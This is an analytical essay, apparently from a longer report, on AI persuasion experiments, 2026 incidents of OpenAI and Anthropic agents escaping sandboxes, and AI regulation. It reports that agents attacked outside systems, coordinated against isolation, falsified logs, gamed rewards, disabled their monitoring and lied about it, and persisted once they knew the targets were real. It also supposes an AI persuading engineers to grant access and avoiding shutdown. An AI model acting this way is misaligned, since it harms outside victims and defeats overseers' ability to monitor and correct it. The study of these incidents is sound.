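*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

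AI beat every group of human persuaders, even though most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and received pay for about eight hours of research.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | How much further AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
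| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The debaters still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. None of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

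The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it could say. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuaders shifted opinions more when they made more factual claims, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

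In the fourth experiment, eighteen professional canvassers and an AI each tried to persuade people to give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers worked for a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. People who talked to the canvassers gave an average of 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning more than their prediction. Trained humans were well below the limit, at least in text, and their slowness, which Narayanan and Kapoor had thought unimportant in most work, was a serious handicap. But the prediction covers only acts against people's own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier test, in which people gave up a £20 bonus, on the grounds that people often give to charity voluntarily. Giving 21 pence to help children is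 even less like acting against your own interest. They also had in mind teams of people with simple software, whereas the canvassers and debaters worked alone and couldn't paste in prepared text.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Fading would hardly matter if an AI needed somebody's approval only once, but it would matter much more if the AI needed the public to tolerate it for years.

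### Persuasion in everyday use

People in persuasion experiments have agreed to sit through an argument, but most people who use a chatbot want help with an email or a recipe, so it may have few chances to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters from three American states.

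The participants spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their views.

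The researchers converted the results into votes on a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer measure of opinion, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

This was partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the message, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even people who did see the message moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. A passing remark is a weak argument, and the covert messages typically contained 54 words about basic income per conversation,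 compared with 212 in the open one.

Some participants also noticed the persuasion. People with the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would probably lose more customers. But the researchers changed only their chatbot's instructions, and they told it to be restrained. A determined company could train a model specifically to persuade, and could also wait until everybody was already talking about the subject.

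Together, the two studies suggest that AI is very persuasive when people spend a quarter of an hour discussing a question with it, but not when it slips a sentence into a conversation about something else. If AI became dangerous, many people would presumably ask an AI about the danger.

Neither study shows how people would react to a visible threat. The participants had no reason to fear the chatbot, and nothing serious depended on what they decided. If an AI had just shut down a hospital, people might refuse to listen to it, or they might listen closely, hoping to hear that the danger was over. They would also hear from officials, journalists and frightened neighbours, whereas the participants heard only one side. People who wanted to restrain the AI could also use other AI systems to make their case, if they had any they could trust.

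The limit Narayanan and Kapoor put on their prediction might offer little protection in such a case. Leaving a dangerous AI running is against almost everybody's interest, but to keep running, the AI would only have to persuade people that it wasn't dangerous or that they should wait for more evidence.

The AI also might not have to persuade the public. A developer can end a run in minutes, so the people who matter most at first might be a few engineers who already work with the AI all day. Suppose it has a 5% chance of persuading any one engineer to give it access it shouldn't have. If any of 20 engineers can grant the access, the AI has a 64% chance of persuading at least one of them. If three particular engineers must all agree, its chance is about one in 8,000. That figure is too low, because it is calculated as if the three decisions were independent, and an argument that convinced one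 engineer might well convince the other two.

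## What do the AI incidents of 2026 show about detection and response?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their own AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. The dates show how long people took to notice the break-ins, respond to them and tell anyone.

The systems were agents, meaning AI that uses a computer to carry out tasks by itself. Most of the trouble happened during tests or training. Companies run such tests in a sandbox, a group of computers supposed to be cut off from the outside world, and they often switch off the usual safeguards to see how dangerous a model can be.

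| Case | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When it stopped | When the developer told the victim | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July | 13 July | 20 July | 16 July |
| OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, date unknown | Unknown | 10 September | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | From mid-May | OpenAI, some weeks before September | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September |
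| Three Claude models in real companies' systems | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | Before Anthropic noticed | 27 July | 30 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, August | Before Anthropic noticed | By 9 September | 9 September |
| OpenAI agents weakening their monitoring | Unknown | OpenAI, date unknown | Unknown | No known outside victim | 20 October |

The delay between the first intrusion and a public account of it ranged from a week in the Hugging Face case to more than seven months in the Opus 4.6 case. Hugging Face is also the only victim known to have detected the intrusion on its own. There are too few cases to prove much, but incidents probably become public sooner when someone outside the AI company has a reason to announce them.

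### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, and some of the test problems turned out to be impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, mostly about how to cheat. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

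Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff correctly traced it to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the next day staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. Staff repaired the damage and the tests resumed on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet a day later.

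The attack on Hugging Face lasted four and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the last action to the afternoon of 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut network access. Three days later, Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it, but it didn't know whose they were. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

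On 19 July another alarm went off at OpenAI because agents had taken control of some of its research computers. Staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because its attacker had used them. That was how OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

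OpenAI stopped the tests about a day after the July alarm, but 23 days after the June alarm and 55 days after the first sighting in May. If research moved ten times as fast as it does today, 55 days would bring about as much progress as a year and a half does now.

The main problem was that people saw agents breaking the rules in May and again in June but didn't understand how serious it was. OpenAI admits in its report that even in early July, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp what the message board meant. A faster alarm would have made little difference, because people thought they could safely ignore it.

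Shutting everything down also took longer than ending a single run. OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models. Staff then found another version, which they shut down on 29 July. OpenAI therefore needed nine days to find and stop everything it wanted to stop, even though it controlled all the computers involved.

It isn't clear how much people did to end the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face cut off the rest of the activity the next day. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so it played no deliberate part in ending it.

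Hugging Face's response is better evidence for the monitoring objection. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI picked out the attack from its security data. AI agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. An open-weight model helped people investigate the dangerous AI instead, although such models can't be recalled if they turn out to be dangerous themselves.

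The attack peaked on Saturday, 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response somewhat.

Investigators also had trouble with the records. The agents had looked for ways to falsify the logs of their own actions, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they used AI that was often unreliable for much of the reading. They didn't examine OpenAI's response, so the account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes from OpenAI.

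OpenAI wasn't using its standard product monitoring on these tests. It later ran that monitoring on a sample of the agents' work and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

### Learning of a breach months later

On 18 June an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, 84 days later, on 10 September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

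The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September. He said he believed that no personal information had leaked, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that Albanese told Sam Altman he was disappointed by OpenAI's late warning, and that the agent may have compromised three other government systems. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reveal delays inside the Australian government as well.

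A rule requiring OpenAI to report breaches promptly could have prevented most of the 84-day delay if the company knew in June. If it didn't find out until September, the rule would have made almost no difference, and only better monitoring would have helped.

In another case OpenAI did know what its agents had done but did not disclose it. From mid-May its agents wrote about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They published their findings on 4 September.

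OpenAI had learned of the episode weeks earlier, according to Reuters reporting summarised by CTech. The company said it saw no need to announce the episode because it resembled others it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It then promised to set rules for when it would disclose such episodes.

The wiki case shows that outsiders can catch what a company leaves out, but also that they can be slow to do so, even when the evidence is on a public website. In a few months, the agents had made hundreds of times as many edits as everybody else had made in ten years, yet no outsider reported it until September.

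### Anthropic searches its old tests

The Hugging Face case also led people to look for others. OpenAI soon reviewed its tests and found more escapes, as CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reported. Anthropic began checking its past tests two days after OpenAI's announcement.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company started its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified the victims on 27 July and published an account on 30 July, only a week after the review began. But the earliest incident dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

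In each test, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a fictional company and told it that it had no internet access. A mistake in a contractor's setup gave the model access, and it attacked real organisations instead. No person stopped any of the attacks while they were happening. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs after recognising that its target was real. An internal research model stopped by itself when it reached the same conclusion, but that may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic replayed parts of the run.

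Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen real computers ran the program before PyPI's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour. That was much faster than any human response in these cases, and it shows that automatic checks can limit the damage even when nobody understands the cause.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

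That is reassuring, but a search that uses AI can make the same mistakes as the AI it is checking. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor accepted that description. A separate monitor that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the same kind of behaviour.

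Anthropic also took longer to understand the incidents than to find them. On 30 July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, since the models had apparently believed that nothing was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, added that misalignment had played a part. The models seemed to have interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Anthropic's fuller assessment, on 9 September, supported this. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the model was on the real internet, it became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable.

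If Anthropic had stopped at its first diagnosis, it might have fixed the internet connection without addressing the behaviour. It took about a month to correct its mistake, even though it was conscientious and had all the transcripts.

Anthropic says in its August post that it had mostly been reviewing samples of its test transcripts after the tests. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It also installed a monitor that can block an escape attempt, end the task and alert a person.

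The same post describes some quicker corrections. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to game its rewards. It threw away three days of training and restarted from a point before the behaviour appeared. But by spring, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. A person had to judge each task the automatic checks flagged, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April, Anthropic froze changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty.

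This human bottleneck should have slowed AI research, but for a while it only weakened the checking. It slowed the research once Anthropic decided to stop and let the reviewers catch up.

### How many cases are there?

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two more. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents in these cases had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent in carrying out their tasks, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

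No outsider is known to have been harmed in these two cases, but they bear directly on whether people would notice a dangerous AI. An agent that turns off its monitoring may be harder to detect than one that breaks into a system, because there may be no victim to complain and nobody else who knows that anything is wrong. OpenAI did find out, which counts in favour of its checks, though it isn't clear how quickly.

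California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, thinks there are many more cases. On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public and developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. The state wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, make it change its practices and take any profits it earned from the current ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

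According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details and answering subpoenas largely with material it had already published (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI replies that every major AI lab has the same problem, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

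No court has tested these claims. If the figure of 80 is right, OpenAI had lost control about four times as often as its 19 published cases suggest, although the state and the company may be counting different things. The legal response was also slow. California sued 118 days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, and a lawsuit doesn't restrain anyone until a judge issues an order.

METR acknowledges that its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, like any list, can't include incidents that nobody caught. The catalogue relies mostly on what companies choose to publish, and METR can't rule out that they have missed or failed to report much more severe incidents. The average detection delay in the known cases is therefore probably too short as an estimate for all cases, because the delay is still growing for incidents that nobody has discovered yet.

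### Did later versions behave better?

If developers have time to learn from one model's mistakes, the next model should make fewer of them. Anthropic has some evidence that this is happening. In September it built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident in which a model could succeed only by attacking something outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

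The improvement was larger by November. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used login credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Developers have also learned something about the causes. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own rewards. None of the models without this training behaved nearly as badly. So faulty training tasks can produce this kind of behaviour, and a company that removes them can expect to see less of it. (Anthropic doesn't think they are the only cause, and it never found a single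 cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.)

This supports the view that developers will correct AI step by step. But the correction came after Mythos 5 had attacked real computers, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment that severe. The company had never tried a hacking test that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether the setting was real. It has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

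The newer model, Mythos 5.2, is also harder to test. It voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This could bias the results in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects somebody is grading its behaviour, but it may behave worse, as Mythos 5 seemed to, if it thinks nothing around it is real. Anthropic's September simulation has the second problem, since the models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

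The two results come from different tests, but combining them illustrates the pessimistic case. Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspects a test in 96% of cases and always behaves well when it does. The 3.1% of cases where it misbehaves would then all fall within the other 4%, so it would misbehave more than three-quarters of the time when it suspected nothing. There is no evidence that the model is anywhere near this bad, but a low average doesn't rule it out.

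A rate of 3.1% can also be dangerous when a company runs enough agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so the 1,200 that used the message board were at most about 6% of the total. The first of them only had to set up the board, and others could then find and join it.

### Were the safeguards keeping people safe?

On 20 October METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

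METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, because of examples that the public version leaves out.

This limits what anyone can conclude from the year's successes. In every case that came to light, the misbehaviour ended before it became a catastrophe. Companies then shut down tests, withdrew models, rebuilt their monitoring and retrained later versions. People who expected clumsy AI systems to give a warning before capable ones arrived can fairly say they were right. They can also point out that one company's disclosure led another to search its own records within days.

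But none of these systems was capable of dominance, and as far as anyone knows, none was trying for it. The Hugging Face agents were pursuing a better test score. Their activity was conspicuous and crashed a service that other work at OpenAI depended on, but they still had access for weeks. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents had tried to escape oversight, yet the company took months to notice what they had done. An AI trying to stay hidden would presumably have taken longer to find.

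Throughout the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic also kept their most useful means of restraint, the ability to stop running the agents. OpenAI misread the signs for 55 days, but it could still end the tests once it understood them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that more capable systems might keep themselves running outside their operators' computers, in networks that would be hard to contain.

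## Would companies and governments restrain AI when it costs them?

Stopping a test when an AI misbehaves costs a company very little, but giving up a better model or a lead over a competitor may cost it billions. The technologies people have given up before were mostly ones they could do without.

### What people have given up before

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should forbid AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people. Aguirre points out that governments have already limited nuclear technology, weapons of mass destruction, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. These limits have had very different results.

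Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and thirty years later there is still no confirmed human clone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In 1974 biologists voluntarily paused some experiments on combining DNA from different species until they agreed on safety rules the next year.

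Governments did not hold back from building nuclear weapons. The United States started its bomb project because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no bomb, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project for that reason. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Treaties and alliances probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

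| Technology | Cost of giving it up | Can outsiders see a breach? | Military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Low | Not until a birth | None | No confirmed case |
| Gene-edited babies | Low so far | Not until a birth | Little | A few births, then a prison sentence |
| Biological weapons | Low for states with other weapons | Rarely | Doubtful | A treaty in 1972, and a huge secret Soviet programme |
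| Chemical weapons | Fairly low | Sometimes, through inspections | Limited | States destroyed their declared stocks, but some attacks continued |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Often | Very high | Nine nuclear states |
| Advanced AI | Very high | Data centres yes, software no | Probably very high | Undecided |

The ratings are rough, but AI looks hard to restrain on all three counts. It may be as valuable to an army as nuclear weapons, and a secret software project may be as hard to find as a secret germ laboratory. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI also earns money.

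Unlike a nuclear bomb, a misaligned AI might act against the country that built it. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to hold back, much as armies have avoided germs that could infect their own soldiers. But it would have to believe this in time, and agreement on restraint can be slow. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima.

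### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised and done

In September 2026, OpenAI said that it didn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that rapid self-improvement wasn't necessarily something to pursue. It said the decision to go ahead should depend on keeping humans in control and on informed democratic choices. In the same post, it reported strong progress towards building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months later. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

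OpenAI can say that these positions are consistent, since it wants the automated researcher to work under human supervision. But the same system could also work without supervision, depending on how much people check its work, and checking becomes a greater burden as the AI gets faster.

OpenAI's chief scientist gave the company's reasons on the same day. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI concentrates on self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful AI to protect computer systems from other AI. He adds that progress in safety has usually come together with progress in capability. For example, developers could monitor a model's written reasoning only after they had built models that reason in writing.

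Pachocki also thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

OpenAI has stopped some work at its own expense. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Other research continued, and most of the computing power its Astra models used in that period went to testing security improvements. OpenAI has promised to slow down or stop again whenever it finds a risk unacceptable, but the promise doesn't specify any measurement that would require it to do so.

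From 2023, Anthropic's policy was to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. The statement's signers weren't persuaded, and accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns against.

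Anthropic's reasoning is sound for one company in a close race, but every leading company can reason the same way, and if they all do, none will stop. The episode also shows that voluntary commitments are weak, because a company can withdraw one just when keeping it would become expensive.

Companies also depend on their own staff to raise objections. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he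 had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He says talking to METR was his job.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the firings could make other employees more cautious about what they tell an evaluator. The three researchers said they feared the company's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement.

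### Laws on AI that stays inside a company

A law that applies only when a company releases a model would miss much of the research that could start an intelligence explosion, because companies use their best models themselves before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

These models may also be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often give their staff versions that comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and give work to other AI systems.

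The European Union's AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, including for its "own use". It exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think using AI to develop the next commercial model shouldn't qualify for this exemption. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use at all.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are more explicit. Large developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review these assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines that word.

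| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025 for general-purpose models | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Does it cover internal use? | Probably, but lawyers disagree | Yes, in part | Yes, in part |
| What regulators receive about internal models | A general description of the company's safety process | A confidential summary of risks, usually every three months | A confidential summary of risks every three months |
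| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Depends on the type of incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

Under these deadlines, a company that knew of a serious breach could not lawfully wait 84 days to report it. The California Governor's Office (2025) says the public can also report possible incidents, so outsiders who find a company's agents misbehaving have an official place to send the evidence.

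But the state laws do not require a company to get permission before it trains a model or uses it for AI research. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Regulators can't independently check the summaries they receive. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before the trials begin.

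Quarterly summaries could also go out of date quickly. In Chan and colleagues' calculation of an intelligence explosion, software quality doubles almost four times in the three months before progress reaches ten times its starting pace. A regulator could read about one system in January and know nothing of its far more capable successors until April. Between summaries, the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose.

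The penalties under New York's RAISE Act are small relative to the revenue of the developers it covers. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so even the smallest of them takes in more than $1 million a day. However, the state's attorney general has announced a special unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

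California's law was stricter before legislators amended it. A California State Assembly analysis lists changes that made the internal risk assessments confidential, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the bill. Chartered Governance Institute's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Union postponed rules for some high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules have little to do with AI research, but the delay shows that governments can postpone a law's requirements after passing it.

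### Bills, an election and a lawsuit

The United States still has no federal law of this kind, though members of Congress have proposed several. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model files. But Kwon and Casper found that the bill could penalise a company only for releasing a model without complying. A company could use a powerful system internally for years without officials knowing to ask about it.

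Other proposals combine new federal rules with limits on state ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft from two House members, which a safety group criticised as too weak on the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that they wanted AI companies to have a legal duty of care and the government to have the power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress overrode the state laws but weakened the federal powers in negotiation, companies could have fewer obligations than they do now.

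Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further that month with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would apply to systems people already use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

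The narrower ban would leave most uses of AI alone, but it would be hard to define. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and Anthropic uses that code to build better AI. If the law banned all such help, it would stop ordinary work at every AI company. If it banned only research with no human involvement, a company could comply by having one person click "approve" once a day. A workable law would need a measure of how much of the research AI does and how closely people supervise it.

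The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for federal AI legislation. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

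Some groups are trying to restrain AI through the courts without waiting for Congress. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Four days later, California sued OpenAI over its rogue agents.

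It would be remarkable if a judge halted an entire industry under a consumer protection law. Unfortunately, if the suit turns warnings into evidence against the people who give them, company lawyers will advise executives to stop.

### Preparing before there is proof

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that governments prepare measures now and activate them as evidence appears, because an intelligence explosion would leave lawmakers little time to write laws. Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark are among its authors, so it would be hard for the companies to dismiss the ideas as unthinkable.

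Governments would first need to know what AI companies are doing. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report how much of their AI research is automated, how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and automated researchers. These figures would help officials estimate the returns to research effort. Companies would also report how they supervise AI that makes important research decisions, and any incidents it causes.

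Reports could still be wrong or incomplete, so the paper also suggests that outside experts test models before companies use them internally. Auditors might also work inside the companies permanently. An auditor at OpenAI in May could have asked why agents from supposedly isolated tests were leaving each other messages, but might not have understood the answer any sooner than OpenAI's staff did.

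Even if people saw the danger, they would still need some way to slow it. Chan and colleagues propose conditions that a company would have to meet before expanding its automated research, such as good monitoring or a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Data-centre operators could prepare to pause particular research jobs without cutting off hospitals and other customers. Governments could also require companies to run the riskiest systems on computers with no outside connection.

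Officials could also prepare by writing emergency plans, rehearsing them in war games, and learning to use AI safely in their own work so that they can respond faster. Citizens would need safeguards against a government that used AI to escape the usual checks on its power.

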